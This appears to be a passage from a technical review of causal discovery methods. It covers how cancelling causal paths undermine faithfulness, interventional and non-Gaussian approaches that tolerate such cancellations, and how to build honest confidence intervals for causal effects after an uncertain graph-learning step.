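For linear models with noise variances of one, Mazaheri and colleagues define a version with a tolerance λ. If an intervention shifts the mean of A by δ, the mean of each most immediate child must shift by at least λ·|δ|. That shift is δ times the coefficient of a single arrow, rather than a sum over several paths, so the condition holds exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in absolute value.

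If the coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1, each arrow violates the condition with probability λ. With m arrows, the condition therefore fails in a fraction of the parameter space equal to exactly 1 − (1 − λ)^m, which is at most mλ. For the ten-variable bipartite graph with 16 arrows, it fails in 15% of the parameter space at λ = 0.01, whereas λ-strong faithfulness fails in almost all of it.

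The comparison makes interventions look somewhat better than they are, because λ means different things in the two conditions. In strong faithfulness, it is the smallest correlation in the observed data. In the interventional condition, it is the smallest response per unit of intervention, so whether a test can detect it also depends on how much the experimenter can change a variable.

### Strong and weak interventions in simulations

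Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random DAGs with ten variables and an expected 25 arrows. Coefficients were between −1 and 1, and the noise was standard normal. They drew 1,000 observational samples and 1,000 samples for each intervention, which reset a variable to a mean of δ with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared the method with PC, using the interventions to orient PC's skeleton, and with IGSP, which searches over orders of the variables using observational data and single-variable interventions.

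| Intervention strength δ | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | All methods about equally accurate |
| 2 | Better than both baselines with interventions on up to three variables at once |
| 5 and above | Better than both baselines with interventions on up to two variables at once |

The lowest average error, an SHD of about 4, came from the strongest interventions (δ = 10) with no limit on the number of variables.

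A rough calculation shows why weak interventions are less sensitive than observational data. Suppose an arrow has a small coefficient β and both variables have a variance of about one. With n observational samples, the correlation test has an expected z of about β·√n. If an intervention shifts the cause's mean by δ, comparing the effect's mean with and without the intervention, using n samples each, gives an expected z of about β·δ·√(n/2). The intervention is therefore more sensitive only if δ exceeds √2, or about 1.4. At δ = 5, it is about 3.5 times as sensitive.

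In another experiment, Mazaheri and colleagues varied δ and the range of the coefficients, with 20 graphs per setting. They limited interventions to two variables and removed leftover arrows with observational independence tests. When the coefficients ranged to at least ±0.5 and δ was at least 5, this combination had an SHD of roughly 4 to 6, about half that of either baseline. PC with interventions did better when both the coefficients and the interventions were weakest.

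These comparisons are not entirely even, because all methods received the single-variable interventions but only the new method could request additional experiments on several variables, which also gave it more data. In the test that Mazaheri and colleagues present as a stress test for path cancellation, all coefficients are drawn from between −0.1 and 0.1. The product of two such coefficients is at most 0.01, so a two-step path can cancel only a tiny direct effect. PC and IGSP do badly there (SHD of 15 to 19, against about 6 for the new method at δ = 5), but mainly because the arrows are weak. No simulation was designed to make strong effects cancel, although that case best supports the method.

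### The price of controlling several variables

The full algorithm may have to control all but one of the variables at once. Mazaheri and colleagues also give a version that controls at most k variables per intervention. For each doubtful arrow, this version looks for the smallest set of variables that blocks every other directed path between the arrow's two ends. It recovers the whole graph if k is larger than the number of variables needed to block all directed paths between any two non-adjacent variables. In the bipartite graph, eight separate paths lead from the source to the final variable, so the experimenter has to hold eight variables fixed while changing a ninth.

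With a smaller k, some false arrows remain. If k = 1, the method cannot distinguish the chain X1 → X2 → X3 from the triangle, because single interventions show only which variables are descendants of which.

Observational data can fill this gap. Once the interventions have established the order X1, X2, X3, testing whether X1 and X3 are independent given X2 shows whether the direct arrow exists. PC never runs this test in the cancelling triangle. In general, after conditioning on every other variable that precedes the effect, the partial correlation between cause and effect is proportional to the direct coefficient, so no other path can cancel it.

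The guarantees assume an acyclic graph, no hidden common causes, and hard interventions. A drug that only partly suppresses a gene leaves it responsive to its causes, so effects along paths through that gene can still cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the required experiments are impossible or unethical in much of environmental and social science.

### Interventions on one variable at a time

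The closest earlier proposal uses only single-variable interventions and aims to recover only the causal order. Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, define ε-interventional faithfulness, which requires that intervening on Xi changes the distribution of Xj by more than ε if and only if there is a directed path from Xi to Xj. They measure the change with a statistical distance, in practice the Wasserstein distance, which for two normal distributions with equal variances is the difference between their means.

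The cancelling triangle violates this condition for every ε, because intervening on X1 does not change X3. Chevalley and colleagues prove that a linear model with randomly drawn coefficients satisfies the condition at ε = 0 with probability one. Like the earlier measure-zero argument, this does not cover near-cancellations. Their algorithm, Intersort, rescales each variable to a variance of one and uses ε = 0.3 in most of their experiments. With a13 = −0.35, an experimenter would have to move X1 by 6.7 standard deviations to move X3 by 0.3 standard deviations.

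Intersort can still find the correct order despite a violation. It searches for the order with the highest score. Placing Xi before Xj raises the score if intervening on Xi changes Xj by more than ε, and lowers it otherwise. Only variables that were intervened on count as Xi. If the experimenter has intervened on all three variables of the cancelling triangle, the highest-scoring order places X1 before X2 and X2 before X3, which is correct even though X1 appears to have no effect on X3.

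With an intervention on X1 alone, the cancellation does cause an error. Placing X1 before X3 carries a penalty of ε and placing X3 first carries none, so the best order is X3, X1, X2. That order contradicts both arrows into X3.

Chevalley and colleagues also derive bounds under a weaker assumption, which requires only the children of a variable to respond to an intervention on it. They say that this allows for cancelling paths, but it does so only if those paths are all indirect. The assumption fails in the triangle, where X3 is a child of X1 but does not respond to an intervention on X1.

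In simulations with 30 variables, 5,000 observational samples and 100 samples per intervention, Intersort found better orders than PC, DCDI and an interventional version of GES in almost all settings. The exceptions occurred when the data matched a competitor's assumptions and few variables had interventions. The follow-up method in *Efficient Differentiable Discovery of Causal Order* (2024) makes the same assumption, so cancellations can cause the same errors.

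### Several systems with one causal order

Without experiments, a researcher may still have data from several related systems, such as different tissues or patients. Chang and Taskin (2026), in *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability*, assume that the systems share a causal order but not necessarily a graph. They score how well each order suits each dataset, then combine the scores across datasets. A simple score is the number of arrows the order needs, which the sparsest permutation algorithm uses.

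The table applies this score to three systems whose arrows all follow the order X1, X2, X3. Only the triangle has a cancellation.

| Order | Cancelling triangle | X1 → X3 ← X2 | X1 → X2 → X3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

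The triangle alone favours two wrong orders, but those orders need extra arrows in the other systems. With all three datasets, the true order ties only with the one that swaps X1 and X2. Chang and Taskin prove that no better result is possible, even if every distribution is faithful, because independences can never identify an arrow between the first two variables in the order.

The other systems help only because their graphs lack arrows that the triangle has. If the second system were a triangle without a cancellation, every order would need three arrows there, and all six orders would tie at eight. If the third system were such a triangle too, the two wrong orders would be chosen, with eight arrows against nine for the others. In Chang and Taskin's theory, differences between the graphs are therefore useful, whereas earlier joint methods mainly benefited from similarity.

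In their simulations with 20 variables and no deliberate cancellations, the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders rose from 0.23 with one dataset to 0.63 with five and 0.92 with twenty. The increase was almost the same when they split a fixed total of 4,000 samples among the datasets, so it was not due to having more data.

They then tested cancellations directly by taking graphs with 20 variables and at least two triangles, and setting the coefficients of two triangles so that effects cancelled. With a single dataset, the method made more errors in the estimated graphs than it did with faithful data from the same graphs. With five or more datasets, the difference was marginal, and with 40 the method recovered the order almost perfectly.

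This is encouraging, but every dataset had its own random graph, so the cancellations occurred in different places. A compensating mechanism in an organism, however, may well operate in every tissue. If all the datasets came from the same cancelling triangle, each would support the same wrong orders, and combining them would strengthen the error.

A shared order is also a substantial assumption. When Chang and Taskin gave 20 systems different orders, joint estimation outperformed separate estimation if the average rank correlation between the orders was at least 0.7 and did worse if it was 0.5 or below.

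### Non-normal noise

With normal noise, the covariance matrix contains all the information about a linear model (*Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders*, 2024). In *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) give general formulas for a collider that reproduces the covariance matrix of any cancelling triangle. If the noise is not normal, equal covariances do not imply equal distributions.

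A linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) has linear effects and independent, non-normal noise terms. Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that the distribution of such a model identifies the whole graph, including the direction of every arrow, provided every arrow has a nonzero coefficient. This condition is minimality, which is weaker than faithfulness, so the result holds even when effects along different paths cancel.

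The proof rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Take two weighted sums of the same independent variables. If the sums are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both must be normal. Yanashima, Kanamori and Suzuki (2026), in *AdaPS-LiNGAM*, illustrate how this reveals the direction between two variables, and the same reasoning works for the cancelling triangle:

1. Substituting the equations gives X1 = e1, X2 = 0.8·e1 + e2 and X3 = 0.5·e2 + e3. X1 and X3 share no noise term, so they are independent whatever the noise distribution. PC still deletes their line.
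2. If the collider X1 → X2 ← X3 were true, the part of X2 that X1 and X3 do not explain would be independent noise. Regression gives this remainder as X2 − 0.8·X1 − 0.4·X3 = 0.8·e2 − 0.4·e3.
3. The remainder is uncorrelated with X3, but both contain e2 and e3. By the theorem, they can be independent only if e2 and e3 are normal. Otherwise the collider is wrong.
4. In the true graph, the remainder of X3 after regression on X1 and X2 is e3, which is independent of both.

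DirectLiNGAM uses this to find the causal order. It looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals from regressing each of the other variables on it, puts that variable first, subtracts its effect from the others and repeats. In the triangle it selects X1, then X2, then X3. Regressing X3 on X1 and X2 then gives the direct effect of −0.4.

This procedure can identify a variable's causes even when effects cancel, for much the same reason that II faithfulness tolerates cancellations. The parent that comes last in the causal order affects the variable only through the direct arrow, so no other path can cancel the effect of that parent's noise. In the triangle, e2 reaches X3 only through X2 → X3.

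### How much non-normality a finite sample needs

The evidence against the collider is now a dependence between uncorrelated quantities, which can be weak. One measure of this dependence is the correlation between the square of X3 and the square of the remainder in step 2. This correlation depends on the excess kurtosis of the noise, a measure of how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution. The sample sizes below are rough because they come from the usual approximation for correlations.

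| Noise distribution (variance one) | Excess kurtosis | Correlation of the squares | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.32 | 70 |
| Student's t, 24 degrees of freedom | 0.3 | 0.044 | 4,100 |
| Student's t, 64 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 0.015 | 33,000 |
| Normal | 0 | 0 | Impossible |

A small sample is enough to reject the collider despite an exact cancellation when the noise is uniform, but when the noise is nearly normal, rejecting it is as hard as dealing with a near-cancellation was for PC. Tests that use other features of the distribution may do better, but no test works for every non-normal distribution at a fixed sample size.

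DirectLiNGAM has a further problem when there are more variables than samples. Yanashima and colleagues point out that centring n observations leaves at most n − 1 dimensions, and each round of subtraction removes one. After at most n − 1 rounds, the variables not yet ordered have been reduced to zero. With the yeast data from 63 organisms, DirectLiNGAM could order only a few dozen of the 5,361 genes before this happened.

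AdaPS-LiNGAM regresses each variable on only a small selection of the earlier ones, and in its developers' simulations its accuracy declined more gradually as the sample size fell. The theory behind the selection assumes a local no-cancellation condition, but violating it does little harm at this stage. In the cancelling triangle, regressing X3 on X1 gives a coefficient of zero, so omitting X1 gives the same residual.

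A stronger version of the faithfulness assumption returns when there are hidden variables. The original LiNGAM method did not need to rule out exact cancellation between paths, but *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, which extends it to unmeasured common causes, does so explicitly.

### Nonlinear effects

Noise can be normal if the effects are nonlinear. In an additive-noise model, each variable is any function of its parents plus an independent noise term. Peters and colleagues show that, if the noise can take any value, minimality only requires that each function really depends on all of its arguments. The distribution then identifies the graph, apart from exceptional combinations of functions and distributions. (*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) extends this to noise whose range is limited but has no gaps.)

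Suppose X2 = 0.8·X1 + e2, as before, but X3 responds to how far X2 is from the value that X1 would lead one to expect:

X3 = (X2 − 0.8·X1)² + e3 = e2² + e3

X3 depends on both X1 and X2, yet X1 and X3 are independent because the effects of X1 on X3 cancel. In the collider X1 → X2 ← X3, the best prediction of X2 from X1 and X3 is 0.8·X1, so the residual is e2. But e2 tends to be far from zero when X3 is large, so the residual is not independent of X3. An additive-noise method would therefore reject the collider, even if e2 and e3 are normal.

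The exceptions matter because they include some cancellations. For a normally distributed cause and normal noise, Peters and colleagues show that the only exception is a linear effect, and one such effect within a nonlinear system can be enough. In the benchmark of Yi and colleagues, the cancelling triangles have

X2 = f(X1) + U2,  X3 = f(X1) − X2 + U3 = U3 − U2

If U2 and U3 are normal with equal variances, we can rewrite the first equation as X2 = f(X1) − 0.5·X3 + noise, where the noise is independent of X1 and X3. The collider is then also an additive-noise model, and it fits perfectly however nonlinear f is, because the arrow from X2 to X3 is linear. This may partly explain why CAM, which assumes additive effects, made more errors on the cancelling data.

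For a fixed function and noise distribution, the exceptional distributions of the cause lie in a space of only three dimensions, so Peters and colleagues conclude that most distributions are identifiable. As with faithfulness, this result doesn't show how many distributions are nearly exceptional. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) addresses that question, but only for directed trees, which have no parallel paths that could cancel. It proves that a method can remain consistent even if the difference between the true graph and the alternatives shrinks as the sample grows.

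### When the functional form is wrong

Peters and colleagues also prove that, if a distribution satisfies the Markov condition for a graph, some set of structural equations with that graph generates it. So the collider can produce the data of the nonlinear example if the spread of the noise in X2 increases with X3. An additive-noise method rejects the collider only because it assumes that this spread is constant. If the collider with uneven noise were the true system, the method would return the triangle with high confidence.

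The same applies to LiNGAM. In the cancelling triangle with uniform noise, the residual of X2 varies less when X3 is far from its mean. A researcher who sees this pattern can conclude either that the triangle is right or that X3 affects how much X2 varies. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the system or an experiment. Raising X2 and checking whether X3 changes would settle the question.

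## Estimating causal effects after an uncertain discovery step

Researchers often want a causal graph mainly to estimate one effect, such as how much a drug changes recovery. They usually learn a graph with PC or GES, regress the outcome on the treatment and its parents in that graph, and report a 95% interval for the treatment's coefficient. If the graph is right, adjusting for the parents blocks every path that starts with an arrow into the treatment, so the coefficient equals the total effect.

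An interval's coverage is the proportion of samples in which it contains the true effect, which should be at least 95% for a 95% interval. The usual interval allows for sampling error in the regression but not for errors in the graph. Strieder, Freidling and colleagues call such intervals overly optimistic in *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models* (2021). Learning the graph from one half of the data and running the regression on the other half does not solve the problem. Chang, Guo and Malinsky point out in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) that if the graph is wrong, the interval may describe a different quantity from the true effect.

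### A confounder or a mediator

Ruiqi Zhao studies this problem in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery* (November 2026), starting with a model of four variables. Suppose X is the dose of a drug, Y is recovery, Z is blood pressure and W is how readily a clinic prescribes the drug. We know that W affects X and that Y comes last. We do not know whether blood pressure influences the dose or the dose influences blood pressure:

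- Z is a confounder: Z = eZ and X = w·W + a·Z + eX
- Z is a mediator: X = w·W + eX and Z = a·X + eZ

In both cases Y = β·X + b·Z + eY. The total effect of X on Y is β if Z is a confounder and β + ab if Z is a mediator.

We can use W to tell the two graphs apart. If Z is a confounder, X is a collider between W and Z, so W and Z are independent. If Z is a mediator, they are dependent unless we condition on X. A researcher can therefore test whether W and Z are correlated. If the correlation is not significant, the researcher treats Z as a confounder and adjusts for W and Z. Otherwise, the researcher treats Z as a mediator and adjusts only for W.

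Let β, b, w and all noise variances be one, and suppose that Z is really a mediator with a = 0.09. The true effect is then 1.09. With 500 samples:

1. The test statistic for W and Z has a mean of about 2, so the test misses the dependence in about 48% of samples.
2. In those samples the researcher adjusts for Z as well. The estimate is centred on 1 instead of 1.09, with a margin of error of 0.088, so the interval covers 1.09 only about 48% of the time.
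3. In the other 52% of samples, the researcher chooses the right graph and the interval has its normal coverage of 95%.
4. The overall coverage is about 0.48 × 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.95, or 72%. (We can multiply because the test result is approximately independent of the errors in both estimates.)

A larger sample improves the coverage for a = 0.09, but for every sample size n there is a value of a, about 2/√n, at which coverage is again 72%. Zhao finds that 72% is the worst-case coverage for this rule when w = b = 1. Choosing the graph whose implied independence has the larger p-value raises the worst case to 89%. If b = 5, the worst cases fall to 14% for the first rule and 61% for the second. Changing the significance level does not solve the problem. When w = b = 1, the best level Zhao tried gives the first rule a worst-case coverage of 78%.

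### Honest intervals and their price

An interval is honest over a class of models if its coverage is at least 95% for every model in the class, including those with very weak edges. This is a uniform requirement, like the uniform consistency that Robins and colleagues proved impossible under faithfulness alone. We can always make an interval honest by making it long enough, so the useful question is how long it has to be.

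Zhao divides the average length of the honest interval by that of the most efficient interval available to an analyst who knows the true graph. The largest value of this ratio over the class of models is called the price of honesty. A value of 1 means that not knowing the graph never makes the interval longer on average, and a value of 3 means that for some model the honest interval is three times as long on average.

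The models are linear with normal noise. The researcher must also know a superset of the true edges, meaning a list of possible connections that includes every real one. Requiring this superset is a substantial assumption, because a skeleton estimated by PC may lack a real edge, as in the near-cancellation example.

### A weak edge between X and Z

If the edge between X and Z is weak, we may be unable to tell which graph is right, but the two graphs imply similar effects. With β = b = 1, the possible effects are 1 and 1 + a, so they differ by only a.

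This difference shrinks as the sample grows. We can confuse the two graphs only while a·w·√n is at most about 3, so the error is at most about 3/(w√n). With w = 1, that is about three standard errors of the estimate that adjusts for W and Z. An honest interval that allows for both graphs is therefore wider than the interval for a known graph by a factor that does not increase with n. Zhao calls an edge like this benign.

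The factor still depends on how strongly W affects X, because a weaker effect provides less evidence about the direction of X – Z. With b = 1 and unit noise variances, Zhao calculates that the large-sample factor is at least 1.27 for w = 1, about 1.47 for w = 0.5 and about 1.83 for w = 0.25. For w = 1, a specific interval procedure achieves a factor of about 1.42, calculated numerically.

### A weak edge from W to X

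A weak edge from W to X is more serious, and Zhao calls it malignant. Suppose Z is a mediator with a = 0.5, and β and b are still 1, so the true effect is 1.5. If w = 0, a confounder model gives exactly the same distribution. In that model, Z has variance 1.25, X equals 0.4·Z plus noise of variance 0.8, and the equation for Y is unchanged, but the effect is 1.

If w is small but not zero, only a weak correlation distinguishes the models. With w = 0.05, the correlation between W and Z is 0.022, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 15,700 samples. With fewer samples, a test is more likely to miss the correlation and leave two possible effects that differ by 0.5.

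At w = 0, a short argument shows how long any honest interval must be:

1. Both models give the same distribution, so the interval behaves in the same way whichever is true.
2. To be honest, it must contain 1 in at least 95% of samples and 1.5 in at least 95% of samples.
3. It therefore contains both values in at least 90% of samples.
4. An interval that contains 1 and 1.5 also contains everything between them, so its average length is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

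This lower bound does not depend on the sample size, while the width of the interval for a known graph shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The ratio of the bound to that width therefore grows in proportion to √n.

### Reporting several intervals

A single interval has to include the values between 1 and 1.5, although neither model implies an effect of, say, 1.25. A researcher who reports a separate interval for each graph can leave those values out. The table shows typical lengths for the example with w = 0.

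| Samples | Known mediator graph | Two separate intervals, total length | One interval containing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 50,000 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.52 |

With 500 samples, the set might consist of the intervals from 0.90 to 1.10 and from 1.38 to 1.62. More data shortens both intervals, but we still do not know which one contains the true effect.

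Zhao proves that this works in general when the outcome is known to come last. The method computes the ordinary 95% interval for each possible graph, adjusting for the treatment's parents, and reports the union of these intervals. The union contains the interval for the true graph, so it covers the true effect in at least 95% of samples, at any sample size large enough to run the regressions. The union can be wider than the interval for the true graph, but the extra width stays bounded as the sample grows. The bound increases with the number of different adjustment sets.

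The proof does not require faithfulness. In the exact-cancellation example (a12 = 0.8, a23 = 0.5, a13 = −0.4), suppose we know that X3 comes last but not which of X1 and X2 comes first. If X1 comes first, we estimate the effect of X2 on X3 by adjusting for X1, which gives 0.5. If X2 comes first, we adjust for nothing and get about 0.30. The set therefore includes the true value of 0.5, whereas the collider that PC returns implies an effect of zero. This result holds only if we keep X1 – X3 as a possible edge even though the two variables are uncorrelated.

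### Classifying weak edges

Zhao classifies a weak edge in a larger graph by deleting it and checking whether the equivalence class of the remaining graph, together with the edge directions known in advance, still determines the effect of X on Y. The effect is not determined if a possible causal path from X to Y starts with an undirected edge.

In the four-variable model, deleting W → X removes the collider that gave X – Z its direction. The path X – Z → Y is then causal only if Z is a mediator, so W → X is malignant. Deleting X – Z leaves X → Y as the only possible causal path, so the effect is determined.

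A third kind of weak edge passes this first check but still causes problems. Suppose we did not know that W affects X. The chains W → X → Z and Z → X → W are Markov equivalent, but they imply effects of β + ab and β, respectively. These effects differ unless a = 0, however large the sample. The edge X – Z is therefore harmless only because we know the direction of W → X.

Zhao applied the classification to every combination of a five-variable graph and a weak edge, assuming only that the outcome comes last. The penalties apply near typical distributions where the weak edge vanishes.

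| Weak edge | Price of an honest interval | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bounded | 8,426 |
| Malignant | At least of order √n | 14,302 |
| Third kind | At least of order √n for some models in any fixed neighbourhood | 4,260 |

In 8,186 of the 8,426 benign cases, the relative width of the honest interval approaches 1 in large samples. This happens if only one equivalence class remains possible, or if the remaining classes give the same effect to a first approximation. These cases make up only 30% of all 26,988 cases. Most of the weak edges in these graphs make a short honest interval impossible. Knowing the direction of some edges, for example from a time order, can help, as it does in the four-variable model.

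The classification considers one weak edge at a time, and its bounds hold only for sufficiently large samples. If any of the possible edges can be malignant, the penalty over the whole class grows at least in proportion to √n, because every edge in the class may be arbitrarily weak. Several weak edges can also cause problems together even if each is benign alone. Zhao covers two weak edges under an additional condition, but the general case is open.

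### Screening the possible graphs

Zhao's interval procedure, double screening, tests every possible graph and discards those that do not fit the data or that violate k-triangle-faithfulness, the condition that limits cancellations within triangles. It then reports the shortest interval that contains the intervals of all the remaining graphs. In the simulations with five variables, the tests together reject the true graph in at most 2.1% of samples, and the interval for the true graph misses the effect in 2.9%, so coverage is at least 95%.

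In the four-variable simulations, a simpler version of this procedure had coverage of at least 96% in every setting. The table gives the lowest coverage of the usual practice and the greatest interval lengths of the other two methods, relative to the interval of an analyst who knows the graph. Each row includes both possible graphs and four values of a between 0 and 1.

| Effect of W on X | Samples | Coverage, one selected graph | Length, screened interval | Length, union of intervals |
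|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 49% | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 53% | 14.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 59% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 69% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 500 | 79% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 94% | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The union is much shorter than the screened interval if W → X is weak. If that edge is strong, the screened interval is shorter because the tests can discard the wrong graph, while the union always includes both graphs.

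For five variables, Zhao drew 20 benign and 20 malignant edges at random. Choosing the graph with the highest likelihood gave a lowest coverage of 25% to 59% on malignant edges, depending on the sample size and the strength of the edge, and collecting more data did not help. On benign edges, the lowest coverage rose from about 80% with 500 samples to 94% with 8,000. Double-screening intervals were typically only 1.11 times as long as known-graph intervals on benign edges. On malignant edges that had vanished completely, they were typically about 4 times as long with 500 samples and 10 times as long with 8,000.

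The figure of 1.11 comes entirely from using 97.1% intervals to account for the screening tests. It is somewhat optimistic, because allowing for uncertainty in the discovery step required no further widening in any of the 20 benign cases. One of these cases still had a ratio above 10 with 2,000 samples.

The user also has to choose k. If k is too large, double screening can discard the true graph as the sample grows. In Zhao's simulations the output was then almost always empty, which signals a problem, but an empty output isn't guaranteed. An exact cancellation within a triangle violates the condition for every positive k. In the cancelling triangle with X3 known to come last, double screening would discard both possible graphs given enough data, although the union of intervals would still cover the effect. Both methods list all the possible graphs, so they are practical only for small problems.

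### Repeating the discovery step

Chang and colleagues account for uncertain test results by running PC many times on the same data. In each run they replace every test statistic with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on its observed value. They discard runs whose arrows contradict each other, compute an interval for every DAG that the remaining outputs represent, and report the union of these intervals.

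With enough runs, at least one is likely to draw statistics very close to their true values. Chang and colleagues also lower the cut-off for dependence as the number of runs grows, so that such a run returns the right equivalence class. With ten variables, 500 samples, 50 runs and the settings in their simulations, the cut-off is about 0.04 instead of the usual 1.96. If the observed statistic is 1, as in a typical sample from the near-cancellation example, the test then accepts independence in only about 2% of runs.

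In simulations with dense ten-variable graphs, the usual confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 65% of the time. Intervals from the repeated runs had about the same coverage as those of an analyst who knew the graph, provided the cut-off was well chosen. At the cut-off that Chang and colleagues recommend, only about 7% of the runs produced a valid graph. Chang and colleagues also applied the method to 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins in cells, where experiments had shown that the protein Erk affects Akt. Six of 100 graphs passed the screening, and the combined interval for the effect was 0.84 to 0.94.

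Chang and colleagues prove that their interval has 95% coverage in large samples for any one faithful distribution, but their theorem does not guarantee this uniformly over all faithful distributions. They prove that the interval matches the one computed from the known graph if all nonzero associations are strong enough. With 500 samples and 100 runs, their formula for this condition requires every nonzero partial correlation to exceed roughly 0.6, which is impossible for some graphs. They describe the condition as very strong and mainly of theoretical interest.

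### Correcting for the selected graph

Another approach keeps a single learned graph and corrects the confidence interval for using the same data to learn the graph and estimate the effect. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of possible graphs. With five variables, there are 29,281 possible DAGs, and the interval becomes about 2.4 times as long. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues, 2022) instead adds random noise to the graph search, which limits how strongly the chosen graph can depend on the data.

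The resulting interval covers the effect as defined by the selected graph, which may not be the true effect. If the search selects the collider X1 → X2 ← X3 in the exact-cancellation example, the target is an effect of 0.4 of X3 on X2, although the true effect is zero. The interval can cover 0.4 at its nominal rate, so the coverage guarantee can hold without protecting against errors caused by cancellation.

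Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Price of Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, use selective inference, which bases the interval on how the estimate varies among samples that would have produced the same discovery test results. Their method works with FCI, a relative of PC that allows unmeasured common causes. For normal data with known noise variance, coverage is exact if the treatment and the adjustment variables include the outcome's whole Markov blanket. Otherwise there is an error that does not vanish with more data. This guarantee again concerns the effect after adjustment in the selected graph. For the true effect, Zhao notes that the result is asymptotic and applies to a fixed distribution that is a positive distance from unfaithful.

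Guo and colleagues also show that splitting the sample need not lengthen the interval much. If about n^(3/4) of the n observations go to discovery, the ratio of the interval's length to that of an analyst who already knows the graph approaches 1 as n grows. With 10,000 observations, this could mean using 1,000 to learn the graph and 9,000 to estimate the effect, which lengthens the interval by about 5%. But this leaves little data for discovery, the step most likely to fail. In the near-cancellation example, a test at the 5% level misses the correlation of X1 and X3 about 71% of the time with 1,000 observations, compared with less than 1% with all 10,000.

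### Testing every possible effect

Test inversion checks, for each possible value of the effect, whether any graph with that effect fits the data. The confidence region contains every value the tests do not reject. Strieder, Freidling and colleagues developed this approach for two variables whose noise terms have equal variance. Zhao reports that Strieder and Drton later extended it to more variables, with guaranteed coverage in finite samples and no condition on the strength of the edges.

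The guarantee therefore holds uniformly near cancellations, but it depends on assuming equal variances, which is justified for few datasets. The regions are also longer than necessary, and the method requires listing the possible graphs.

The table compares the methods that produce an interval or a set of intervals for an effect.

| Method | What it covers | Main conditions | Uniform near unfaithfulness? |
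|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | True effect | Large sample, fixed faithful distribution | No |
| Gradu and colleagues | Effect in the selected graph | Noise added to the search | Not for the true effect |
| Guo and colleagues | Effect in the selected graph; true effect in large samples | Normal data; fixed faithful distribution for the true effect | Not for the true effect |
| Strieder and Drton | True effect | Equal noise variances | Yes |
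| Union of intervals | True effect | Normal data, known superset of edges, outcome last | Yes |
| Double screening | True effect | As for the union, plus k-triangle-faithfulness | Yes, for the chosen k |

### Confidence sets of graphs

Some researchers instead report every graph or causal order that is compatible with the data. Several equivalence classes may fit a sample of modest size, so Edgar and Battey (2026) use likelihood tests to build a confidence set of models (*On inferential equivalence classes of causal models*). They also study which wrong models remain in the set when the parameters are barely detectable.

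In the near-cancellation example, a likelihood test of this kind always keeps the triangle in the confidence set, because the triangle fits any normal distribution. It also keeps the wrong collider in about 83% of samples of size 500, which is how often PC misses the correlation. In those samples, PC reports only the collider, while the confidence set contains both graphs.

Wang, Kolar and Drton (2023), in *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings*, test causal orders instead of graphs because there are far fewer orders. Their method does not require a minimum strength for each edge, although they note that consistently estimating the graph would require one even if the order were known. If the model is wrong, the tests may reject every order and leave the confidence set empty. If the model is linear with normal noise, every order fits perfectly, so no valid test of fit can narrow the set.

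Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, build on the repeated PC runs of Chang and colleagues to construct a confidence region for the CPDAG. They change the cut-off to reduce spurious differences between runs. In their simulations, this makes the collection of graphs much smaller while keeping good coverage. Their coverage guarantee is asymptotic, like that of Chang and colleagues.
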